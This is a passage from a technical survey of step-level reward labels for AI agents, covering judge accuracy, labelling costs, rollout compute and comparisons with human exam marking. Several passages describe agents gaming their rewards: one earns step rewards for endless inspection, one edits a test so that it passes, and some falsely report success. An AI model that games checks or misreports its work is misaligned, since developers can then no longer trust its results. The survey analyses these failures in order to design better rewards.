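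| Tasks | Average steps | Steps labelled correctly | First error found | Approving every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from Wikipedia | 4 | 75.8% | 70.4% | about 53% |
| Web research | 7 | 79.7% | 65.2% | about 38% |
| Calls to software tools | 10 | 81.8% | 64.0% | about 77% |
| Customer service | 14 | 83.4% | 63.6% | about 66% |

(An attempt without errors counts as a hit in the fourth column if the judge finds none.)

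In the sets with longer attempts, the judge labeled a larger share of steps correctly but found fewer first errors, so the share of steps a judge labels correctly is a poor guide to whether it can do credit assignment. On calls to software tools, the best judge scored only about five points above the baseline of approving every call, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 64.9%, well below that baseline.

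Both of the judge models that Fan and colleagues examined in detail called too many steps correct. They had most trouble with neutral steps, such as a search that might or might not be useful, and often labelled these correct. Collecting more labels from the same judge won't correct this bias. The video-editing agent exploited a similar fault when it earned step rewards for endless inspection.

Imperfect step labels can still help choose between finished attempts. In a test on web research, each judge saw eight attempts at a task and picked one that it thought had succeeded, with or without using its step labels to decide among those. The step labels improved the choice for all five judges and raised the best score from 56.6% to 64.2%. Always choosing a successful attempt where one existed would have scored 77.4%. Judging from the percentages, the test appears to have had only 53 tasks, so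 the smallest improvement, 1.9 points, probably came from a single task.

### Judging whole attempts

An alternative is to ask a judge which of two whole attempts is better. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of attempts by tool-using agents. Many of the worse attempts were made by changing one detail of a good attempt. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, chose correctly 70% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Skill on one kind of task did not carry over to another. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals, at 84.8%, but scored 45.8% on the hardest plans with several user requests.

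Accuracy held up for inputs below about 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The number of turns had a less regular effect:

| Turns | Language models comparing two attempts | Reward models scoring each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

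The shortest attempts are among the hardest to judge, so length alone doesn't explain the difficulty. The kind of task also changes with the number of turns, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length. The collapse above 32,000 tokens seems to rest on few cases. The longest single attempt has fewer than 30,000 tokens, so only an unusually long pair, read together, could exceed 32,000.

The judges' typical mistakes are more informative for training than the averages. Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly. They also rewarded agents for repeating a failed call unchanged, treating any retry as a recovery. When a user changed a request midway, weaker judges gave credit for completing the original plan. A step judge with the same biases would reward activity whether or not it advanced the task.

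A judge with 70% accuracy is still useful for choosing among attempts. Wang and colleagues had judges pick one of four attempts on a separate test of tool use. Taking the first attempt scored 48.7, and always picking the best would have scored 61.5. Picking with Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, which achieved about half the possible gain. A judge that was near chance on Plan-RewardBench did no better than picking at random.

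In OSReward, Sun and colleagues tested 27 models on a seemingly easier question, whether an agent that operates a computer through its screen completed its task. The strongest models did reasonably well on the full set, but on the hard cases the best model scored below 70% and the average was 52%, about chance. The most common failure was a false success, in which the agent says it has finished when it hasn't. The models relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots.

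The rules for the human labels make this harder. An attempt with a correct answer still fails if the agent neither obtained nor checked that answer on the computer. Sun and colleagues' labels look like outcome labels but also depend on how the agent worked, so a judge has to read the whole attempt to reproduce them.

### Why the faulty step is hard to find

An agent can fail without taking any visibly wrong step, whereas an error in a proof usually corresponds to a line that doesn't follow from the lines before it. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that some attempts fail because the agent left out a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively. If an agent refunds a customer without checking the purchase date, the mistake is the missing check, so there is no step for the judge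 to mark. The judge can blame the refund, but the refund might have been right if the agent had checked first.

An error can also become apparent long after the step that caused it. Suppose an agent looks up a customer called J. Smith, finds two records and opens the wrong one at step 2. The next six steps are sensible for that record. At step 9 the agent compares email addresses and they don't match. A judge that looks for the first sign of trouble will blame step 9. Training on that label would discourage the check that exposed the mistake.

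Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, formalise this problem for written reasoning. They ask two questions about each step:

- Does the step follow from the problem and the steps accepted so far?
- Is it a sound basis for the next step?

An ordinary judge reads forward, asks only the first question and stops at the first "no". The proposed method, PRO, also flags a step when the answer to the first question is "yes" but the answer to the second is "no". Because of this added check, it never flags a step later than the ordinary judge does, and sometimes flags one earlier. The paper also proves that two solutions can receive identical answers to the first question at every step and still differ in where trouble first appears, so no method that uses only those answers can always locate it.

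These results follow almost directly from the definitions. They concern where an error becomes visible, which may be later than where it began, so PRO has two more stages. It splits doubtful passages into finer steps and checks them again, then compares possible sources of the error, partly by rewriting them. In the J. Smith example, finding the source would depend mainly on the last stage, because the second question looks only one step ahead. Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements over strong methods on general, medical and structured reasoning, but they did not test agents.

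A judge can also reject a bad solution for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues argue that most research on overseeing AI systems can't detect this because it scores only the verdict. They assembled difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, along with solutions in which experts had marked the errors. On some of these question sets, experts were better at finding flaws than the strongest models of early 2025.

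### Learning to find errors from final verdicts

If people find it difficult to label steps, a developer might train a step judge without step labels, as Fan and Cong do with their method, TIPS. A model reads a finished attempt, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or not, and then gives a verdict on the whole attempt. Fan and Cong train the model with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. Training should also reinforce careful checking of steps if that checking leads to more correct verdicts.

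This worked well in mathematics. On ProcessBench, a judge has to find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, is high only if the judge does well on both flawed and correct solutions. A model with 4 billion parameters rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on about 3,200 attempts labelled only as right or wrong. Without special training, GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored about 79, while o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. An older 7-billion-parameter judge trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels scored 56.5, although it started from a different model and did not write out its reasoning.

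The gains on agents were much smaller. The table shows how often three models found the first error in the agent trajectories from AgentProcessBench.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.5% | 45.0% | 2.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 41.5% | 46.0% | 4.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.7% | 49.1% | 5.4 points |

All three remained far below the 66% of the much larger Gemini model. One of the twelve individual results got worse, by 3.2 points.

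Fan and colleagues explain the difference with a bound from information theory. Let D be the true verdict, Y the true step labels, R what the judge knows from reading the attempt before it reasons, and Z its written reasoning. Write H for uncertainty in bits and I(Z; Y | R) for what the reasoning adds about the steps. If the judge's verdict is wrong with probability P, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(P) − H(D | Y, R)

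The first term on the right is how uncertain the verdict is before the judge reasons. Subtracting H(P), the uncertainty of an event with probability P, gives the minimum that the reasoning contributed to the verdict. Some of that contribution may be unrelated to the steps, but this part is at most the last term, which is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even if the judge knew every step label.

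Suppose the verdict starts as a toss-up (1 bit of uncertainty) and the trained judge is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits). In mathematics the step labels nearly determine the verdict, so knowing them might leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about it, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. For an agent that can fail because of a missing action, the step labels might leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty, which lowers that minimum to 0.03 bits.

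The bound supports a weaker claim than the results do. A judge that can tell only that a solution is wrong already has information about the steps, because at least one must be bad, so it could satisfy the bound without identifying which one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved rather like this during training. Its verdicts on solutions improved quickly, but its ability to find the first error peaked early and then declined. A version of the same model that had first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. The method seems to need a model that already tends to check steps.

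The improvement also depends on written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had a model reason before giving its labels, its score for finding errors rose by 13.9 points in the first pass through the data, compared with only 0.7 points without reasoning. Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model, trained only on final answers, likewise learned something about steps.

If step labels are available, training a judge on a small number of them may improve it more than TIPS does. In a separate experiment on AgentProcessBench, training on 800 labelled trajectories raised a judge's step accuracy from 55.3% to 74.6% on 200 other trajectories. Step accuracy doesn't measure how often the judge found the first error, so this gain can't be compared directly with the gains from TIPS.

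### Ranking actions by expected success

Developers have proposed many other ways to score steps automatically, including a model's confidence in its own action and the similarity between the current state and the goal. Most papers test such a signal by training an agent with it, which is expensive and makes it hard to separate the quality of the signal from the effects of other training details. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) tests the signals directly. For a state with several possible actions, it estimates each action's Q-value, the expected result if a strong reference policy takes over after that action. A signal does well if it ranks the actions in the same order as their Q-values.

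A comparison of 21 step-level signals in four environments, using six open models, found that simply prompting a model to judge the action consistently beat the specialised methods from recent papers across environments and model sizes. *SignalBench* reports the same finding, but it has the same numbers of methods, models and environments and seems to be an earlier version of the work, so it isn't independent support. The result is a reason to be cautious about elaborate methods, but it doesn't show that prompting is accurate enough to train on, since the best of 21 signals may still make many mistakes.

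The measure has the same gaps as other progress labels. Suppose the hotel agent has just found the leap-year fault, and a strong policy would then pass the tests 97% of the time after correcting the calendar, 99% after editing the test and 96% after rereading the code. A signal gets full marks only if it ranks editing the test first, so a judge that rejects the edit loses marks. Even if the agent couldn't edit the success check, the measure would not reflect whether the agent was honest or broke a rule along the way.

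Rankings also ignore the size of differences, so placing a 96% option above a 97% one counts as much as a serious misjudgement. The best action for a strong policy is not always the best for the agent in training, which may be unable to complete an ambitious plan.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get step scores from two models that a developer often already has: one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. If training made an action more likely, the score is positive, and if training made it less likely, the score is negative. For a policy π* that maximises reward under a penalty for moving away from the earlier model π₀, they prove that

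A*(s, a) = β log (π*(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

A* is the advantage of action a in state s, called the progress advantage. When training penalizes moving away from the original policy, with β setting the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each action's original probability by exp(Q*(s, a)/β), then divides by exp(V*(s)/β) so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action's score is β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its original one, which for the best policy equals Q* − V*, the advantage. (Both values take the penalty into account.) If training raises an action's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, its score is β × 1.10, and if training lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05, the score is β × −1.39.

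DPO uses the same expression for rewards, but randomness in the environment makes it inexact for that purpose. Oh and colleagues show that it still gives the exact advantage, because Q* already averages over the environment's possible outcomes.

The method needs no step labels or extra rollouts, which makes it attractive where an agent's actions can't be undone. Oh and colleagues used it to choose among attempts, to predict whether an attempt would succeed, and to locate the step at which a group of agents failed. Across five benchmarks and four model families, it beat scores based on the model's confidence and several trained reward models. It located failures almost as well as a method trained for that purpose. However, they chose how to combine token scores into a step score separately for each task, which may inflate the results.

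The theorem also assumes that training has reached the best possible policy for its reward, but real training stops well before that. Oh and colleagues extend the argument to methods that have no explicit penalty but limit how much an action's probability can change. These limits usually apply to each update separately, so a policy can still change a lot over many updates. The scores also hardly distinguish good actions from bad if the earlier model is too similar to the trained one, and mostly reflect changes in style if it is too different.

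Even under ideal conditions, the score measures progress towards whatever the original training rewarded, including any shortcuts.

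## What step labels cost

Most step labels require expert time, money or computation, unlike the scores that Oh and colleagues derive from two existing models. But they don't always require more than outcome labels do. An expert who has to read a whole attempt to judge its result needs little extra time to note the first bad step. When a program can check the result, however, outcome labels take almost no resources to produce, and step labels require additional time, money or computation.

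### Human time

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 mathematics solutions, about 11 per solution. They trained on about 800,000 of these, leaving out those used for quality control and those from tasks the labeller couldn't complete. At ten seconds a label, collecting the full set would have taken about 3,000 hours.

In the first phase, the researchers had labellers rate several candidate next steps at each point in a solution. Labellers could write a new step if all the candidates were bad, and the solution then continued from one of the approved steps. Step-level preference pairs require this kind of data, but it was cumbersome to collect. Many candidates were repetitive, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress. After about 40,000 labels, the researchers switched to solutions that the model had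 already written in full, and labellers stopped labelling each one at the first bad step.

Annotators can make fewer decisions than there are step labels. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, but their annotators only had to mark the first major mistake in each solution, so one decision labelled about six steps. Evaluating the trained models took more reading than labelling this training set. Two raters each checked 200 solutions from each of ten versions of the system, for a total of 4,000 readings.

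The final answers to the 7,118 training problems in that study are one to four tokens each, or at most about 28,000 tokens in total. Worked solutions of 200 tokens each would total 1.4 million. This comparison overstates the human effort saved, because someone still has to solve each problem to know its answer.

Outcome labels for agents can take a long time too. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours of human time labelling 1,128 computer-use attempts as successes or failures, which is about 43 minutes per attempt, or 47 for each of the 1,019 they kept. That time covered three full readings of every attempt, a review of 282 split decisions, another check of the candidates for the hard set, and some extra labels, such as the type of error in a failed attempt. Each reading therefore took at most about 14 minutes on average.

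People can judge short replies much faster. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed 4,200 judgements by 32 professional annotators, who chose the better of two replies in a conversation or declared a tie. A judgement took 56 or 57 seconds on average, depending on the task, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud, which took another 275 to 309 seconds per judgement. A judgement with an explanation took about six times as long as one without. Labelling steps probably falls between the two, since it shows where an attempt went wrong but not why.

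### When the first mistake comes free

Without an answer key, an expert who only needs to judge whether a ten-line solution is correct can stop at the first wrong line. To add a step label, the expert only has to write down that line's number. If every line is right, the expert has to read all ten for either kind of label.

A program can check thousands of final answers against an answer key almost instantly, but an expert still has to read each solution to find the mistake. Most MATH problems have answers that a program can check this way, so a developer working on them would pay extra for human step labels. Lightman and colleagues' argument that step and outcome labels cost the same applies to more complex subjects, where they expect easily checked answers to be less common.

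For agents, either judging the result or finding the first mistake can take more work. An agent may recover from its first mistake, so an expert judging the result may have to read further than one looking for the mistake. In other tasks, the expert can skip the steps and open the finished file. A label for the first mistake also covers less of what matters in an agent's attempt. In the hotel repair, it would miss the edited test. Labelling every step would catch the edit, but the work grows with the length of the attempt.

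### Prices for people and models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each human preference between two chatbot replies cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Some of the authors labelled pairs without pay, so the full cost was probably higher. A team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, the team would need about two years to judge the 259,000 attempts in Pu and colleagues' AppWorld training run, even if agents' attempts took no longer to read than chatbot replies.

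A model can do this much faster. Sun and colleagues report that judging their full set of 1,019 attempts once costs about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, or about 10 and 4 cents per attempt. Judging 259,000 attempts would therefore cost about $25,000 with Opus or $11,000 with GPT-5.5. A judge that costs $3 for the full set would do it for less than $800, but the cheapest judges are much less accurate on hard cases. Sun and colleagues also trained open judges that cost 30 to 60 times less than the frontier models and came closer to their accuracy than other cheap judges did.

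These prices cover one verdict per attempt. Step labels cost more if the judge assesses each step in a separate call, because it has to reread the history every time. For an attempt with 50 steps and 100,000 tokens, the judge reads 100,000 tokens in a single call, but about 2.5 million across 50 separate calls. Doubling the number of steps would quadruple the total for separate calls. Some developers also collect several votes per step. The video-editing study used three per turn, so at 40 turns per attempt, its 6,400 attempts would require about 770,000 votes.

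Developers can combine human and model labels. In one example, Liu and colleagues assume that a human label costs $0.50, a label from a model that has seen similar human-labelled pairs costs $0.05, and automatic filtering costs $0.01. A budget of $50,000 then buys either 100,000 human labels, or 50,000 human labels and 500,000 model labels. The example also includes several million filtered pairs in the second option, but those would cost tens of thousands of dollars more. But in one comparison, selecting training data with models alone raised their reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human selection raised it by 2.3.

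### Labels from rollouts

Computation can replace both people and model judges if a program can check the final result. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced step labels for mathematics that needed no human annotators. It used a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a probability from repeated random trials. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes the procedure. A policy continues the solution k times from the end of step t, a program checks the final answers, and the step gets the score

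c_t = (number of rollouts that reach the correct answer) / k

The 2024 paper counts the solution so far as correct if at least one rollout succeeds. This rule needs few rollouts on easy problems but many on hard ones. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time from a sound step, there is a 17% chance that 8 rollouts will all fail and the step will be mislabeled. Reducing that chance below 1% takes 21 rollouts, or 90 if the policy succeeds only 5% of the time.

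Measuring progress takes more rollouts, because the developer has to tell two success rates apart. Suppose the policy has about the same chance of success, p, before and after a step, and makes n rollouts from each point. The difference between the two measured rates then has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For a true difference of δ to equal two standard errors,

n = 8p(1 − p) / δ²

Near a 50% success rate, detecting a step that changes the chance of success by 5 points takes 8 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 800 rollouts. Even then, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Larger effects take far fewer rollouts to detect, only about 30 for step 3 of the hotel repair, which raised the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.55.

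At 800 rollouts per step, a 50-step trajectory needs 40,000 rollouts. Each rollout averages about 25 steps, so labelling the trajectory takes the agent about a million steps. At ten seconds a step, that is 116 days in one copy of the environment, or just under three hours in 1,000 copies. The same million steps would allow 20,000 complete attempts with outcome labels, about three times as many as the video editor's outcome-only training used.

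With n rollouts per step, a trajectory of H steps takes n × H(H − 1)/2 agent steps:

| Steps in the trajectory | Rollouts | Agent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,000 | 36,000 |
| 50 | 40,000 | 980,000 |
| 100 | 80,000 | 3,960,000 |

The compute needed to label steps with rollouts grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because a longer trajectory has more steps to label and each rollout is longer. It may grow even faster in practice. If a typical step affects the outcome half as much when the task is twice as long, each step needs four times as many rollouts, and the total compute rises 16-fold.

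Developers rarely need such precise labels, because a reward model trained on many noisy labels can average out much of the error. With 8 rollouts per step, labeling a 50-step trajectory takes about 9,800 agent steps, but each estimated success rate has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points.

The 2024 paper also saves rollouts by searching for the first mistake instead of labelling every step. It runs rollouts from the middle of the solution. If none succeeds, the mistake is probably in the first half, and if any succeeds, the search moves to the second half. Each check halves the range, so six checks are enough for 50 steps. This works only if the policy rarely recovers from a mistake, which is more plausible in mathematics than for a coding agent that can revert its changes. For agents, Verified Critical Step Optimization saves rollouts by running them only from promising alternative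 actions.

### Labelling fewer attempts

Developers can also use active learning, which reduces the number of labels needed by choosing attempts that a reward model will learn more from. Lightman and colleagues trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each. They then selected the highest-rated solutions, making sure that 80% had wrong final answers. Each of these wrong solutions contained at least one mistake despite its high score.

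They estimate that this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. The estimate comes from their smaller experiment, which used a model's labels instead of human ones. The method also needs an answer key to identify the wrong solutions, so it is hardest to use where outcome labels are expensive.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DARS, a method that saves calls to a judge model by sending it only failed attempts. DARS represents a task as a set of conditions, some of which depend on others. The judge reads a finished attempt once and marks which steps meet, break or repair a condition, and a fixed formula turns these marks into step rewards.

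Chen and colleagues applied the failures-only rule when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on household tasks in ALFWorld. Calls to the judge fell from about 116 to 14 per training update as the agent improved. Each update took 340 to 420 seconds with their method, DARS, and 270 to 400 with GiGPO, which compares actions taken from matching states. After 500 updates, the DARS agent succeeded at 96.9% of unseen tasks and the GiGPO agent at 86.9%, although each figure comes from a single training run. A smaller judge trained to imitate the original worked about as well, so a developer could avoid paying an outside provider for every call.

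Both ways of saving focus on failures, so they can miss shortcuts in successful attempts. The hotel repair passes its tests, so a judge given only failed attempts would never review it.

### One budget spent five ways

Suppose a developer has 800 expert hours, the same number Sun and colleagues had, to spend on training an agent for 50-step tasks. One expert reads each attempt, and a full reading takes the 14 minutes calculated above. The other times in the table are assumptions.

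| How the experts spend 800 hours | Time needed | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Checking only the final state | 2 minutes per attempt | 24,000 outcome labels |
| Reading each attempt and judging the result | 14 minutes per attempt | About 3,400 outcome labels |
| Doing the same and marking the first mistake | 15 minutes per attempt | 3,200 outcome labels, with the first mistake in each attempt |
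| Reading each attempt and labelling every step | 39 minutes per attempt (14 minutes, plus 30 seconds per step) | About 61,500 step labels on 1,230 attempts |
| Writing programs that check results | 2 hours per task | Automatic outcome labels for any number of attempts at 400 tasks |

If experts cost $50 an hour, the budget is $40,000. For one attempt, an outcome label from a full reading costs about $12, a full set of step labels costs about $33, and a frontier model's verdict costs about 10 cents.

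When an expert has to read the full attempt anyway, marking the first mistake is worth doing because it adds only about 7% to the reading time. Labelling every step takes 2.8 times as long as judging the result from a full reading, so it is worthwhile only if the agent learns more from one fully labelled attempt than from 2.8 attempts with outcome labels. If experts can judge the result from the final state, the agent must learn more from one fully labelled attempt than from about 20 with outcome labels.

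Ren and Xie's worst-case bounds suggest that outcome labels could require up to 50 times as many attempts as step labels for a 50-step task whose outcome is the sum of its step rewards. That would favour step labels in both cases. But the comparison assumes that step labels have no systematic errors, and the training experiments on agents did not measure this ratio.

Where experts can write programs that check results, doing so is a much better use of their hours than labeling steps. The programs can label new attempts throughout training, whereas expert labels cover only the attempts the experts read. Pu and colleagues trained their agent on 90 tasks. On these assumptions, writing checks for that many tasks would take 180 hours, and the remaining 620 hours would let the experts read about 2,650 attempts that passed. If one passing attempt in 1,000 used a shortcut, the experts would have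 a 93% chance of reading at least one that did, and the developer could then correct the check that let it through.

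## How human problem solving is marked

Teachers have long known that a pupil can pass tests for the wrong reasons. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. His class used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), an American programme in which children worked through exercises alone and moved on when they scored at least 80% on a test. An aide marked Benny's answers against a key and returned them directly to him, so his teacher learned of a problem only if he raised it.

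When Erlwanger asked Benny to explain his work, it turned out that he had been using rules of his own:

| Question | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 7.48 − 7 | 7.41 | 0.48 |
| 2/10 as a decimal | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 11/4 as a decimal | 1.5 | 2.75 |

For both multiplication and addition, Benny counted the decimal places in the question and gave his answer the same number of places. This works for multiplication, so on a test of that topic alone he would have appeared to have fully mastered it. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and put a decimal point in the sum. He got 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and saw nothing wrong with that.

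The key listed only one form of each answer, so the aide also marked correct answers wrong, such as Benny's 2/4 when the key gave ½. Benny concluded that answers which look different are often really the same, and that his own were right "no matter what the key says". After that, he no longer took a cross on his paper as evidence that a rule was faulty. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit.

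Erlwanger blamed a testing programme that rewarded correct answers however the pupil got them, along with exercises that gave Benny no reason to discuss his ideas with anyone. Erlwanger then gave him two remedial sessions a week. Five weeks after the sessions ended, Benny could convert 29/10 correctly but still gave 0.07 as the answer to 0.3 + 0.4. The study shows that a pupil can get good test results for years while seriously misunderstanding the material, though a single case can't show how common this was.

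### Finding the faulty rule from the answers

Benny's mistakes were consistent, and a teacher can sometimes infer a pupil's method from consistent mistakes without seeing any working. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) describes a computer system designed to explain why a pupil makes a mistake, whereas ordinary marking only identifies it. The system represents a skill as a network of smaller procedures, and a "bug" is a fault in one of them. Brown and Van Lehn report that this system and its successor analysed the work of thousands of pupils and helped produce a large catalogue of subtraction bugs.

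Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger one. The pupil gets 68 − 25 right, but answers 36 instead of 24 for 62 − 38, and 56 instead of 44 for 91 − 47. Careless slips would rarely produce exactly those two numbers, so the two wrong answers are strong evidence of the bug. A teacher who records only "right, wrong, wrong" loses that evidence.

Developers of AI agents could use failed results in the same way. If the hotel's booking program gives a wrong count only for stays that include 29 February, developers can identify the fault from that pattern before reading the code. But subtraction has few steps, and researchers could list its common bugs in advance, whereas nobody has such a list for a 50-step research task. The method also depends on the questions, since a test without borrowing would never expose this pupil's bug.

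### Marks for working

Most examiners look at the working, and they usually follow a mark scheme that sets out what earns each mark. Bramley (2009), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, compared several kinds of scheme using 38 public examinations taken in 2006. An objective scheme gives the only acceptable answer. A points-based scheme lists things that each earn a mark, and the examiner looks for them in the response. A levels-based scheme describes several standards of work, and the examiner picks the one that fits best.

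A team leader had re-marked a sample of each examiner's scripts, which gave Bramley more than 114,000 pairs of marks on individual questions. The table shows how often the two marks were identical. The last column shows how often they would be identical if every mark carried the same small, independent risk of disagreement.

| Marks available | Objective | Points-based | Points-based, predicted |
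|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 94.4% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 92.0% | 90.3% |
| 4 | 97.0% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| 6 | not reported | 85.0% | 81.5% |

The prediction is 0.967 raised to the power of the number of marks, and it is close to the real figures. Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89.1% of agent steps. By the same calculation, which assumes that disagreements are independent, they would agree on every label in about 32% of 10-step trajectories and 0.3% of 50-step ones. Disagreements probably cluster in difficult trajectories, so the true figures should be higher, but two people will still rarely agree on every label in a long trajectory.

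Agreement was lower on questions with more acceptable points than marks. One of Bramley's examples asks for two types of rock when three would be correct. Agreement was also about six percentage points lower when the answer took two or more sentences than when it was a diagram, formula or similar response. An agent's steps tend to have both features, because several next moves may be reasonable and the agent often explains its moves in prose.

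An examiner can raise agreement between markers by allowing fewer answers, but Bramley warns that the question may then test something else. Jones and Inglis (2015), in *The problem of assessing problem solving*, argue that this has happened to school mathematics in England. They describe an exam question in which a certain calculation on any two-by-two square of calendar dates always gives 7. A pupil can get full marks by doing the calculation, without noticing the pattern or explaining it. They suggest that the need for reliable marking has filled exam papers with short questions like this.

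Jones and Inglis asked four question writers for an exam paper that nobody would have to mark, to see what they would write without that constraint. The 94 mathematics teachers who reviewed the paper thought it was better than a normal one at testing problem solving, but worse at testing mathematical content. The researchers then commissioned a mark scheme, which ran to 16 pages. One question shows a swimming-pool notice that gives a measurement as 1.000 m, and asks why the notice is silly. Under the scheme, reproduced in the slides for the study, *The problem solving problem*, a pupil gets one mark for pointing out that there are too many zeros and two for explaining that the figure is accurate to the nearest millimetre. A pupil who misreads it as 1,000 metres and objects that this is too deep for the shallow end still gets a mark for engaging with the question.

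### When an early mistake spoils later steps

Mark schemes also have a rule for mistakes that affect later work. Under "error carried forward", a candidate who gets a wrong answer in one part of a question and uses it correctly in the next part loses marks only once. Bramley gives an example from physics, in which the candidate has to calculate the energy used by three lamps in 12 hours:

0.018 × 12 × 3 = 0.648 kilowatt hours

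Suppose a candidate had earlier calculated a lamp's power as 0.020 kilowatts instead of 0.018. Their answer to this part would be 0.72, which is wrong, but it would get full marks because the method is right.

Unlike examiners who carry an error forward, labellers of AI trajectories have generally counted an early mistake against later steps too. If an agent opens the wrong J. Smith's record at step 2 and then handles that record sensibly for six steps, Fan and colleagues' rule penalises all seven steps, whereas an examiner would penalise only step 2. The examiner's method assigns credit more precisely, since the agent made one bad choice and the next six steps would have been fine with the right record.

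The rule requires an examiner to redo the later work with the candidate's own number, and Bramley cites research by Suto and Nádas in which questions with error carried forward were marked less accurately. In training, if each later step earns credit on its own terms, an agent might also exploit the rule by misreading a hard task as an easy one and then solving the easy one perfectly. A formula like DataPRM's, which scores every success above every failure, would limit this.

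### One grade for the whole piece

Instead of counting points, examiners can grade the work as a whole, usually with a levels-based scheme, but they tend to agree less about such grades. Jones and Inglis cite a study by Murphy (1982) in which the correlation between examiners was 0.98 on two biology papers and 0.61 on a third. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one examiner's marks perfectly predict the other's.) The papers with lower agreement were the ones with essays. *The usefulness of detailed marks within the levels of levels-based mark schemes* suggests this is likely because long answers need more interpretation and more often contain something the scheme didn't anticipate.

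However, the difficulty may come from the long answers rather than the levels. When Bramley compared questions worth the same number of marks, agreement was slightly higher for points-based schemes at 4 marks, about equal at 5 to 9 marks, and higher for levels-based schemes at 10 or more. This comparison is weak because the levels-based questions worth many marks came from only a few subjects. Team leaders may also have let an examiner's essay mark stand unless they seriously disagreed with it.

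Developers therefore have less reason to write a detailed list of criteria for every task. A list makes the judge's reasons easier to inspect, but it may not make two judges more likely to agree about long, open-ended work.

### Asking which script is better

In comparative judgement, judges see two scripts at a time and say which is better, without using a mark scheme. A Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a score for each script. Reward models learn from preference pairs in much the same way, but they also have to predict scores for work that no judge has seen.

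Jones and Inglis tried this on the problem-solving paper, which 750 pupils aged 14 or 15 had taken. Judges chose the more mathematically able pupil of each pair. The researchers also had all the scripts marked with the 16-page scheme. A second group of judges and a second marker repeated the work on about 250 of the scripts.

| | Marking | Comparative judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors for all 750 scripts | 3 teachers with at least 10 years' experience | 15 judges with 1 to 10 or more years' experience |
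| Correlation between first and second assessment | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Correlation with pupils' predicted grades | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Time allowed | 6 minutes per script | 72 seconds per comparison |
| Total time for 750 scripts | 75 hours | 72 hours |

(The totals follow from the time allowances and the 3,607 comparisons. They leave out training, and one judge complained that the software made 50 comparisons an hour impossible.)

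Marking was therefore slightly more consistent than comparative judgement, and the two methods took about the same time. Comparative judgement did not need a mark scheme or very experienced markers. Jones and Inglis think it would have a clearer advantage on more open tasks, since the exam paper in their study still resembled an ordinary examination.

The judges can't have checked every step. At 72 seconds a comparison, they had about three seconds for each page of the two 11-page scripts. In a survey afterwards, 13 judges rated originality, a well-structured presentation and an attempt at every question about as influential as formal notation and vocabulary. One judge said it was hard not to mark down pupils who wrote rude comments about the questions. The judges' preferences therefore reflected more than the final answers, but they were overall impressions and can't replace step labels.

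### How many comparisons it takes

A common measure of whether the resulting scores are trustworthy is scale separation reliability:

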